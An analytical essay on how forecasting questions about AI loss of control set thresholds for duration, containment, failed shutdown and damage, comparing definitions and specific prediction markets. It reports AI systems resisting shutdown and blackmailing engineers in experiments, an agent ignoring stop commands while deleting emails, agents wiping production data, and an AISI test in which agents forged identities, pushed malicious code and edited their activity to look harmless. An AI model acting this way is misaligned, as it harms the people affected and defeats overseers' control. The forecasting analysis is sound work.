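# Duration, containment and failed-shutdown thresholds in forecasting questions about AI loss of control

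## What a question about loss of control has to specify

A forecasting question asks for the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Websites such as Metaculus collect people's probabilities and score them once the outcome is known. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out according to the outcome. These questions suit elections and interest-rate decisions, where an official body announces the result and few people dispute what happened.

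Forecasters now ask questions about AI systems, and one they most want to ask is whether humans will lose control of one. Loosely, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. For example, it might copy itself onto machines it has no permission to use, or carry on after its operator (the organization or person running the system and entitled to stop it) has told it to stop. No official body announces a loss of control, so the question's writer has to state in advance which observable event will count.

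Those written conditions are the question's resolution criteria. The resolver who applies them may be the person who wrote the question, the platform's staff or a panel. Questions of this type normally resolve NO by default if nobody has shown a qualifying event by the closing date.

Defaulting to NO is harmless for an election but matters a good deal for an AI incident, because NO then covers both the case where nothing happened and the case where something happened but no outsider could prove it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 14 practitioners to assess how far outsiders could detect loss of control from public information. It found that many of the most informative traces, such as internal logs, are proprietary. Dates can also make a question ambiguous. Suppose an AI agent (a system that takes actions on computers by itself) escapes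 its test environment in December, the question closes on 31 December, and the company publishes an account in February. Two careful resolvers can give opposite answers unless the criteria specify whether the event or the report must come before the closing date.

A question can resolve YES because of an event its writers did not mean (a false YES), or resolve NO although the event they meant took place (a false NO). Either error corrupts the forecasts as well as the record. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is (p − o)², where p is the probability she gave and o is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. If she gave 80% to an event that took place, her penalty should be 0.04, but it is 0.64 if the question resolves NO for lack of proof. After one or two such penalties, a sensible forecaster starts predicting how the question will be resolved instead of whether the event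 will happen.

Anyone who reads the forecast then has to undo the mixture. Write q for the chance that the intended event takes place, m for the chance that the resolver misses it if it does, and f for the chance that some other event triggers a YES if it does not:

P(YES) = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f

Suppose, for illustration, that the intended event has a 5% chance of happening (q), that the question fails to resolve YES in 40% of cases where it happens (m), and that the question resolves YES in 5% of cases where it doesn't (f). The chance of a YES is then 3% plus 4.75%, or 7.75%. This is fairly close to the true 5% only because the two errors partly cancel, and about six in ten YES resolutions would come from the wrong event. When the intended event is rare, even a small chance of a false YES can account for most YES resolutions.

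### Competing definitions of loss of control

A question such as "Will humans lose control of an AI system by 2030?" needs to define loss of control, because specialists do not agree on what the phrase means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes existing work for often failing to define control or what exactly people lose when they lose it. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the phrase technically covers both a chatbot slipping past one of its guardrails and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown while it gathers resources across the globe. Two forecasters who agree about what is likely to happen could therefore give very different answers. One with the chatbot in mind should answer close to 100%, while one thinking of the superintelligent agent might answer 2%.

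The natural remedy is to borrow a definition from an official document. Several documents offer one, and the choice between them can determine the question's answer in advance.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, used "loss of control" for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead required that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". "No clear path" describes what people can see at a given moment, so an incident could meet the 2025 definition and stop meeting it days later, when an engineer finds a way to regain control. The 2026 wording depends on how difficult recovery is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo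 Research, had noted that the 2025 wording left open whether a system counts if people can regain control of it only with great difficulty and expense, and the 2026 wording includes such systems.

This definition is somewhat more useful to a question writer, since people can add up costs. But it gives no figure for "extremely costly", and a resolver cannot establish by a closing date that regaining control is "impossible", only that nobody has done it yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also keeps the older wording, "no clear path", so a question that referred to "the standard definition" in late 2026 could mean at least two different definitions.

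Neither wording mentions damage, and an event can be hard to recover from without doing catastrophic damage. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without causing the internet to collapse. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases an emergency response plan on the 2026 wording, but reads it as covering only scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk. If nobody could eradicate a self-copying agent but it did very little harm, the question would resolve YES on the wording alone and NO on Gruetzemacher's reading.

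The EU defines loss of control differently in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which AI companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Code's definition, which concerns humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition does not mention whether humans can regain that ability, and Stix and colleagues conclude that the Code does not necessarily imply irreversibility. They offer two cases that arguably fit it already: a system that cheats to get a high score on a test, and a coding system that wiped an entire production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Regaining control of the coding system was simple, so the database case does not meet the safety report's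 2025 wording, even on its broadest reading.

The word "reliably" in the Code's definition is also difficult to apply, because reliability is a rate and a forecasting question needs an event. Ignoring one command in ten would probably show that people cannot reliably direct a model, while ignoring one in a million probably would not. The definition does not include a threshold, so a resolver would have to choose one.

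The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, sets the lowest threshold. Its definition of loss of control lists seven kinds of behaviour joined by "or", so any one is enough. The first covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators", which a single broken instruction would satisfy. Others include operating beyond the intended scope, altering safety constraints without authorization, and subverting shutdown mechanisms. Only the last item mentions harm, covering a system that "otherwise" behaves unpredictably in a way harmful to humanity. A lawyer could perhaps argue from the word "otherwise" that the other six require harm as well. The definition applies to any AI system, since the bill's computing threshold (more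 than 10²⁶ operations in training) is part of a separate term, "advanced artificial intelligence system". A forecasting question that used this definition should therefore resolve YES on the day it opens.

This drafting may be deliberate. The bill would set up a Department of Energy programme to test AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents, and a broad definition has little downside for a government that wants developers to look for problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is worded to separate severe hypothetical scenarios from the everyday misbehaviour of existing systems. Neither document was written for a resolver, who needs an event rare enough for its probability to be worth knowing and visible enough to tell whether it happened.

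Definitions also differ on whose control has to fail. Under the safety report's definition, the system must be outside *anyone's* control. The definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank quoted by Bollinger and colleagues, concerns the human operator, who is "no longer able to prevent or constrain undesired and unintended outcomes". Suppose a company cannot stop its own agent and calls its cloud provider, which cuts off the servers ten minutes later. This would be a loss of control under the Institute's definition but not under the safety report's, because the provider could have stopped the agent at any time.

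### Five moments in an incident

A question writer can avoid much of this by leaving the phrase "loss of control" out of the criteria and asking about events that leave a timestamped record. When an AI system goes beyond what its operator permits, the incident has up to five moments that someone could in principle date. The table illustrates them with an invented case in which a company leaves an agent running over a weekend.

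| Moment | Invented case | What would date it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized activity begins | Friday, 22:00 | System logs, which investigators usually read afterwards |
| The operator learns of it | Monday, 09:00 | An internal alert, or a complaint from a victim |
| The operator tries to stop it | Monday, 09:20 | The record of a command, a revoked credential or a cut connection |
| Activity ends | Monday, 09:50 | The last trace on any machine, including other people's |
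| The operator confirms containment | Wednesday, 17:00 | A statement by the operator or an investigator |

The last two moments need separate rows because nobody knows at 09:50 on Monday that the activity is over. Gruetzemacher's own sequence runs from detection through verification, containment and removal of the threat to recovery. Gruetzemacher allows that a contained system may survive, and warns that a hostile one could leave dormant copies that restart when containment relaxes. If a copy restarts on Thursday, the activity only paused on Monday and Wednesday's confirmation was wrong.

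Some of these moments already appear in regulation. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) ("GPAI" is general-purpose AI) must give the EU's AI Office the start and end dates of any serious incident, or their best approximation. A first report is due within two days of the company becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These reports are of limited use to forecasters. Dates cannot settle a threshold in hours, and although companies must describe their response, the required items do not include the time of the first stop attempt. The reports also go to the AI Office and not to the public. Finally, the Code counts an incident as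 "resolved" once the company has adopted corrective measures, which could be before or after anyone confirms containment.

Not every incident has all five moments. An agent may finish what it was doing before anyone notices, in which case nobody tries to stop it. Passive loss of control has none of the five. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 distinguishes it from active loss of control, where a system undermines human control. In the passive kind, people hand decisions to systems too fast or too opaque to oversee, or stop checking systems because they trust them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts both kinds under one heading. A question built on the sequence above will miss the passive kind, and its wording should say so.

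For incidents that do have a beginning, question writers have four criteria to choose from, and each is a measurement on the same sequence.

To test for a failed shutdown, a resolver checks whether activity continued for longer than an ordinary stop would take after the operator tried to stop it. In the invented case, it continued for half an hour.

A question about duration has to specify when the clock starts. Time at large runs from the start of unauthorized activity to its end, whether or not anyone tried to intervene. Time after stop runs from the first stop attempt to the end of the system's last activity. In the weekend case, time at large is 59 hours and 50 minutes and time after stop is 30 minutes, so a question with a 24-hour threshold would resolve YES if it used the first measure but NO if it used the second. Both measures differ from how long the damage lasted. Bollinger and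 colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 and instead deleted and rebuilt the production environment. The outage lasted 13 hours, but that figure does not measure how long the agent itself was active.

The outside-help criterion is met if the operator could not have contained the system without help from another party, such as a cloud provider or the owner of a machine the system had entered.

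Unauthorized acquisition covers any compute, money, accounts or access that the system gained without its operator's permission. This criterion doesn't depend on how long the incident lasted or whether anyone tried to stop the system. An agent that buys server time without permission but halts at the first command meets it, but doesn't meet the failed-shutdown criterion. An agent that ignores the command and runs for another week on the machine it was assigned meets the failed-shutdown criterion but not this one. None of the four criteria directly measures how hard it was to regain control, though time after stop and outside help are close to what Stix and colleagues call persistence, which they grade alongside severity.

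Forecasters disagree about how far an incident must go before it counts as loss of control. Some would resolve a question YES on the first verified act outside the operator's control, while others would wait until control has proved hard to regain. A third group would ask several questions with rising thresholds, so that one incident can resolve the lower ones YES and leave the higher ones open.

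## The case for a low bar: count the first verified act

People who would count the first verified act want a question that resolves while its answer is still useful, and questions with a high bar often don't. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* resolves YES only if such an incident causes over $100 million in damage in 2026. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, put the chance at 25% on 9 May 2026. A YES would come only after the disaster had happened, and people would learn little from a NO, since most traders already expected a year without a $100 million disaster.

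A question about one confirmed act of resistance or power-seeking (an AI system gathering money, access or influence that nobody gave it) can resolve much sooner than a question about catastrophe, and forecasters need the practice. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, that most research on forecasting accuracy covers horizons of two years or less. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast decades ahead. Someone who only answers questions about catastrophe by 2100 may never find out whether she is good at it. Questions with a low bar would give her some scores earlier, which would also help anyone deciding whether to listen to her.

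A NO on a low-bar question can also reassure people. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger looked for questions that would change their minds. A NO on one question, about a set of dangerous capabilities, would make the worried group somewhat less worried, because models would have improved for years without those capabilities appearing. The sceptics ranked demonstrations of harmful power-seeking among the events that would most change their views. A NO on a $100 million question can't offer the same reassurance, because the question would also resolve NO for many dangerous systems.

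Finally, how long a misbehaving agent runs and how much it breaks depend heavily on who happens to be watching. One operator might catch it after ten minutes, while another might not notice the same system until after a long weekend. A forecaster who wants to know about the system should prefer counting the first verified act to setting a threshold for duration or damage.

These are good arguments for a bar that a resolver can apply, but "the first verified act" needs many clauses.

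### Resisting shutdown by the end of 2024

Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown* required good evidence, by the end of 2024, that an AI system had taken concrete steps of its own accord to resist shutdown in the real world. The market set no minimum duration or damage. Its creator promised to resolve it by "best judgement" and listed what they would consider.

An incident counted as "known" if the evidence was compelling by itself, or if relevant experts widely accepted the incident even though the details stayed private. A certainty of about 90% was enough. This generous test reduces the risk of a false NO when the best evidence is in a company's internal logs. For example, if OpenAI had announced a case and the AI community had believed it, the market could have resolved YES.

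The evidence also had to show that the AI was resisting shutdown specifically. A military drone that attacked its operator for unknown reasons would not count, because the attack could have another cause. The best evidence would be a scratchpad (text in which a model writes out its reasoning) that recorded an intention to resist, followed by action. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes an AI safety director at Meta whose own agent deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her repeated commands to stop. The agent may have failed to process the commands, so its behavior doesn't show that it was trying to prevent a shutdown. If the incident had happened in 2024, the question's creator should probably have wanted to see the logs before resolving YES.

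"Concrete" meant a deliberate action that worked or had a plausible chance of working against intelligent humans. A chatbot that begged its user not to switch it off would not count, nor would a model that wrote down a plan but never acted on it.

The remaining tests excluded simulations and any behaviour that people had deliberately elicited, including for alignment research, which rules out much of the published evidence. The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers experiments in which models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 bypassed shutdown commands or threatened engineers with blackmail. The monitor classed them as a hazard because they had caused no direct harm. Even if researchers had run these experiments a year earlier, the market should still have resolved NO.

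The exclusion is reasonable because a determined experimenter can get a model to do many things. But it discards the findings of the people who look hardest, and leaves the resolver dependent on a spontaneous case that someone happened to record. The market resolved NO on 1 January 2025. It set a low bar for duration and damage but quite a high one for motive and provenance, so the NO is weak evidence that systems in 2024 would have accepted shutdown.

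### A public "rogue AI" incident by 2029

Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* has no shutdown requirement. It resolves YES if a major AI that nobody trained to cause harm "causes or attempts to cause significant harm" and the public finds out. The creator may also use private information if the law allows it. "Major" means close to the state of the art, and in April 2023 the creator counted GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude as major.

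The creator reads "attempts" liberally, on the grounds that many models lack meaningful agency. A language model that started telling people not to install security updates would count, even without a plan behind the advice. Occasional dumb advice from ChatGPT would not count, even if following it would do harm. The difference seems to be between a pattern and an occasional mistake, but the criteria give no rate at which mistakes become a pattern and no figure for "significant harm".

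The examples of a YES are more dramatic, and include an assistant that installs hidden software to switch itself back on and a chatbot that blackmails users and can follow through. The non-examples include a student who trains an AI to break out of toy sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running untrusted software), even if the AI then breaks out of a real one. The creator explains that the question concerns "spontaneously developing harmful goals" and not unexpected capability. This is hard to reconcile with the liberal reading of "attempts", under which a model needs no goals, and a resolver with a borderline case would have to choose between the two readings.

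The market was open and trading at 89% on 12 July 2025, before any of the 2026 incidents, so a YES would surprise almost no one.

Traders in markets like this one are also betting on how the resolver will judge the outcome. In another Manifold market, on the first real "AI safety incident", a trader offered to bet the price down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and did not rest on the author's own assessment. That market inspired a stricter one on Manifold, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, where a trader made the opposite complaint. The trader predicted that nothing would ever satisfy the words "directly and unambiguously" and that this would "say more about the resolver than the question".

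### A developer disabling its own system by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the third wording for its 2024 study. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series based on the study, includes that wording as one of four nearer-term indicators of whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.

Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gives the criteria in full. Credible sources must report that AI developers attempted to disable or destroy a system of their own creation, which cost at least $5 million to develop, after it displayed at least one of seven behaviours:

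- requisitioning a large amount of compute
- opening or taking control of a bank account or crypto wallet
- trying to manipulate humans into acting on its behalf
- infiltrating the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquiring or interfering with weapons
- propagating itself, or circumventing attempts to curtail its activities
- hacking

The system must have acted autonomously, but it need not have resisted anything. The criteria require only an attempt to disable it, so a shutdown that works at once counts as much as one that fails. This is useful for early warning, since people would like to hear about such a system while they can still switch it off, though it will seem odd to someone who thinks loss of control means that shutdown has failed.

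The rest of the wording is too loose. The title refers to a shutdown "due to" power-seeking, but the criteria require only that it come "after" the behaviour. Companies routinely retire old models, so if a model hacked a website in 2026 and its developer withdrew it in 2028 to save money, the question would literally resolve YES. It is also unclear whether "disable" covers stopping a single run of a model or only withdrawing the model altogether. If stopping a run is enough, the bar is very low. The criteria have no equivalent of the 2024 market's real-world clause, so behaviour in a simulation might count.

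On the other hand, the phrase "of their own creation" means that a shutdown by a customer, a cloud provider or a government tester cannot resolve the question, however alarming the behaviour.

In the study, eight superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) gave the event a 38% chance on average, and five AI experts gave it 54%. The public versions attracted similarly few people. On Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, 12 forecasters put it at 70% on 8 October 2024, and the Manifold price was 66% on 17 May 2025. Both questions were still open then, and both figures predate the incidents of 2026.

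The question was partly designed to produce middling probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues explain that their question writers adjusted thresholds that made either answer too likely, and considered possible false YES and false NO cases for each draft. After a YES, the superforecasters would multiply their probability of human extinction from AI by 2.4 on average, and the experts would multiply theirs by 1.4. After a NO, the experts would multiply theirs by 0.6. Applied to the expert group's average of 17%, these multipliers give about 24% after a YES and 10% after a NO, a respectable gap for a question with no damage threshold.

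The same study shows that a low bar can make a question less informative to people who already expect a YES. Another question asked about deceptive behaviour by 2030, and would resolve YES if a top AI company publicly reported that its own model had been deceptive. The experts thought this 66% likely, and a YES would raise their estimate of extinction risk by a factor of only 1.1. The superforecasters thought it 32% likely, and a YES would multiply their much lower estimate by 3.2. With samples of only five and eight, the exact numbers are not reliable.

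A warning may also reduce the danger. Will Aldred, commenting on a summary of the study by the Forecasting Research Institute, argued that an early incident suggests AI is more dangerous but may also galvanize governments into acting. He added that the most dangerous systems might be good at giving no warning. The institute replied that in its adversarial collaboration, the worried group would lower its estimate of doom after warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. This is a particular problem for low bars, because an incident that does no damage may be too small to provoke the response that makes a warning valuable.

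### The AI Security Institute's 122 test runs

*Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a real case we can use to test these wordings. AISI had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, across 122 runs. It deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network.

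AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions occurred in about one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of Sol's 35 runs, and none of the other five models' 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented identities to vouch for the code and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. According to a diagram from AISI's technical paper, reproduced in Willison's blog post *Incident Report* (2026), a suspicious outsider tested the code in a sandbox, and the agent briefly gained access to that sandbox. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

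The case supports the argument about luck. AISI says that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had been tired that day, a question with a damage threshold might have resolved differently, even though the agent behaved the same way.

It is debatable how unsanctioned the attacks were. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the lack of filters. AISI responds that an agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. That is a fair point, but a resolver's job would be easier if the operator had written down what it did not permit.

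Setting closing dates aside, the three wordings would treat the incident differently:

| Question | Likely answer | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted shutdown (Manifold) | NO | The agents were trying to solve a task, not to avoid shutdown |
| Public "rogue AI" incident (Manifold) | Probably YES | The liberal reading of "attempts" |
| Shut down after power-seeking (Manifold) | NO | AISI stopped the runs, and it had not created the models |

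The YES is only probable because, on a strict reading of "attempts", the agent might not have attempted to harm anyone real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, its reasoning traces show it deciding that GitHub, the site that hosted the code, was probably real, but apparently taking the developers there to be part of the test. The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face is a better candidate for the third question, because OpenAI had to contain agents it had built itself.

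The incident is also a reason to ask whether an act occurred rather than how many did. AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mostly from one sustained line of activity. Someone resolving a question on the number of incidents in 2026 could count this as 19, 10 or one.

### Whether a bar met this often is still informative

The AISI case was one of several. Krueger lists three incidents from three weeks in March 2026: the deleted emails, an agent that published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code, and a Chinese agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. If events like these keep meeting the threshold, a YES may no longer distinguish a world where AI systems are badly out of control from one where they rarely misbehave.

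A little arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose each run of an agent has a chance r of producing a qualifying act, and that the runs are independent. Over N runs, the chance of at least one such act is:

P(YES) = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

Suppose r is one in five in a bad world and one in a thousand in a much better one. Over ten runs, the chance of a YES is 89% in the bad world and 1% in the better one, so a YES is very strong evidence of the bad world. Over 10,000 runs, the chance is above 99.9% in both, so a YES is almost no evidence of either. Real runs are not fully independent (at AISI, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind), but a question that requires just one act anywhere still becomes less informative as people run more agents, even if the agents themselves don't change.

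Defenders of low bars can accept all this. They would say that a low bar is meant to be crossed early and that the date of the crossing is the useful information. If a market closing in 2024 resolves NO and an identical one closing in 2026 resolves YES, something changed in between.

This is a good reply for questions with close deadlines, a fixed wording and a consistent resolver. It is weaker for a market that runs to 2029 or 2050, because the market provides no further information once the first case arrives. The first verified act also may not be the first act, so a crossing in 2026 could partly reflect when people started looking. AISI noticed the July activity through general monitoring and is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

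Rates are more useful than first occurrences because they remain informative after every model has carried out the act once. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

A new question on whether any AI agent will take an unsanctioned action against real people in 2027 would therefore be nearly worthless, since almost everyone should answer YES. The narrower wording from 2024 may still be worth asking with a new date. None of AISI's 19 actions would satisfy its shutdown clause, and forecasters would still learn something new from a spontaneous, well-documented attempt to avoid being switched off.

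## The case for a high bar: count only control that is hard to regain

People who want a high bar argue that an operator who can end an incident with one command still controls the system, even if it did something outrageous a minute earlier. They would resolve a question about loss of control YES only if people regain control with great difficulty or never regain it. The AI Security Institute's test runs would not count, because the institute ended them all within an hour of the alert.

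A low bar also lets in ordinary malfunctions. The OECD's monitor lists a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a year's worth of a professor's lecture notes instead of doing its task. The files were recoverable, but the monitor's AI-generated label is still "AI Incident", on the grounds that the harm was real. This is reasonable for a database of harms. But a forecasting question with the same standard would resolve YES for this incident, and a minister who saw only the question's title might think something much worse had happened.

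Stix and colleagues argue that without a clear definition, people may repeatedly raise false alarms over events that fall short of loss of control, and others may come to dismiss the whole threat as remote and speculative. If questions resolve YES over lecture notes in March and an unwanted purchase in June, few people will take it seriously when another resolves YES in December over a system that nobody can switch off.

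Supporters of a high bar can also partly answer the objection that the outcome depends on who happens to be watching. This is a good objection to counting damage, but a weaker one to counting how hard control is to regain, which depends on what happens once people know about the system and are trying to stop it. A careful operator and a careless one would both struggle with an agent that had copied itself onto a thousand machines, though the careful one might have caught it before it made the copies.

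Finally, Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be substantially easier to detect and verify than milder ones. If a government has to disconnect part of a country's network, a resolver can tell that something has gone wrong without a company's internal logs, though she may still need them to show that an AI system was responsible.

### Apollo Research's three bands

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They looked for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a bad outcome, and kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions, including the EU Code's and the Senate bill's. That gave them 40 scenarios. They then dropped the ones too vague for a cost estimate, which left 12.

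They placed the 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both the AI system and the harmful process it has set off. They compare this to halting a row of dominoes partway through its fall. Standing the dominoes back up is a separate job, so a slow rebuild after everything has stopped would not make an event persistent.

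Each axis runs from 0 to 100, and a scenario's score depends on its estimated economic cost:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so every ten points multiply the cost by about 30. Stix and colleagues divide the graph into three bands:

| Band | How hard the event is to contain | Economic cost | Scenarios plotted |
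|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Easy, at little or no cost | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost | From about $1.4 billion to just short of existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Impossible | Existential catastrophe, such as human extinction | 4 |

Deviations include a coding system wiping a production database and OpenAI's agent Operator buying something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. In one of the Bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The other Bounded scenarios include engineered pandemics, a large war and an economic disruption. All four Strict scenarios end in human extinction.

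The line at $1.4 billion (a score of 62) comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, an exercise that the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the greatest threats to the country. The assessment set the minimum losses for a "national-level event" at $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues took the highest figure and adjusted it for inflation.

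A different choice would have changed the threshold considerably. A cyberattack by an AI agent that did $500 million of damage to power stations would count as a national-level event under the 2011 assessment, but only as a Deviation under the taxonomy.

Stix and colleagues warn that none of their boundaries is exact and say they are meant to give people intuitions for talking about loss of control. The upper boundary is only illustrative, because they also found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe. The taxonomy is therefore too imprecise to justify a resolver answering NO at $1.39 billion and YES at $1.41 billion.

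None of the 12 scenarios falls below the lower threshold, and Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not cover the everyday misbehaviour of current systems. The inference has some support, because a single broken instruction satisfies the Senate bill's definition, so the four definitions can't have screened out small events. But people who write scenarios about future AI rarely include a $10 million mishap. The least costly of the 12 costs about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, so the same scenarios would fit a threshold of $5 billion or $20 billion equally well.

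A larger problem for question writers is that the graph has only one measurement on it. Stix and colleagues found it difficult to estimate the cost of persistence separately, so they gave each scenario the same dollar estimate on both axes. They defend this by pointing out that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions tend to cost more. That is probably good enough for pandemics and wars. It doesn't help with the events a resolver would find hardest, such as one that did enormous damage and stopped at once, or one that did very little damage but that nobody could stop.

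### What "extremely costly" and "impossible" would look like

Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible", which the 2026 safety report groups together, because they call for different preparations. People need a response plan for the first kind, but no such plan would help with the second, so the useful work has to be done before control is lost, for example by making sure that people can always shut down power stations by hand.

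To resolve a question on "extremely costly", someone has to add up a bill, and it isn't obvious what belongs on it. The damage done by the AI system is one candidate. The cost of containing the system is another, and Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes:

- Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre.
- Class 1 measures include shutting down cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots.
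- Class 2 measures are emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure, such as power, over a wide area.

Outsiders could observe many of these measures more easily than the AI system itself. For example, newspapers would report it if a government cut the power to half the country. But the class doesn't answer the question, because Gruetzemacher says incidents in all three classes can be extremely costly and the boundaries between the classes are unclear.

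People may also take stronger measures than they need. Suppose a nervous government disconnects a cloud region to stop an agent that its developer could have switched off in a minute. A resolver who judged by the class of response would wrongly resolve the question YES. To avoid this, she would need evidence that weaker measures would have failed, but Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification.

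In some cases nobody would try to regain control, so there would be no actual cost to measure. Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities should turn to Class 1 or Class 2 measures when an incident does roughly as much damage as the measures would. This is sensible policy, but a self-copying system that did little harm would never meet the condition. Regaining control of it might be extremely costly, but the resolver would have to estimate that cost without a real attempt to go by.

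"Impossible" is worse, since a resolver can only observe that nobody has succeeded yet. Gruetzemacher notes that impossible cases would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, so many people could still be alive to dispute the answer. Gruetzemacher's main proposal is to use security engineering to turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones, so the answer could also change without any change in the AI system. A question writer would do better to replace "impossible" with an event that can be dated, such as a government announcing that it has given up trying to remove a system.

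### Damage as a stand-in for difficulty

Because it is hard to observe how difficult control is to regain, many question writers count dollars or deaths instead. Manifold's market on a $100 million incident in 2026 shows what can go wrong. Under its AI-written description, a system is out of control if it operates in ways its developers did not intend, evades human oversight, *or* behaves autonomously in harmful ways. The definition does not cover whether anyone can regain control. The market therefore has a low bar for loss of control. Its bar for damage is higher but still not very high, since $100 million scores 54 on Stix and colleagues' scale, well inside the Deviation band.

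Under its description, the market resolves NO if the AI system was operating as designed, even if it caused harm, or if the damage came from human misuse. The damage must be quantifiable and directly attributable to the system's uncontrolled behaviour, and the incident must be public by 31 December 2026. It's unclear whether the cost must be public by then too. An incident in November could easily cause $100 million of damage that nobody has finished counting by the deadline.

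The same market's background mentions a hallucinated (invented) chatbot answer that supposedly erased $100 billion in shareholder value within hours. A repeat in 2026 might resolve the market YES, because economic harm from market disruptions counts as damage and no developer intends a hallucination, even though there would be nothing to contain. But the background also lists hallucinations among the things that fall short of "true loss of control", which a resolver could use to justify a NO.

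Damage is an imperfect measure of how hard it is to regain control of an AI system. One trader commented that it was hard to imagine a $100 million incident without an AI system autonomous enough to root itself permanently in some unsecured servers, but other question writers list exceptions among their examples of YES. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* would count the crash of a plane with an AI pilot if the losses were high enough, even though nobody has to regain control of a crashed plane. In a copy of the market from 30 October 2025, traders put the chance of a qualifying incident by the end of 2030 at 71%, but that is not a forecast about systems that are hard to stop.

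The same caution applies to the most careful survey on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth wave of its expert panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the probability that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median answers were:

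- 62% among experts
- 70% among superforecasters
- 35% among members of the public

Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035 and a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of very roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

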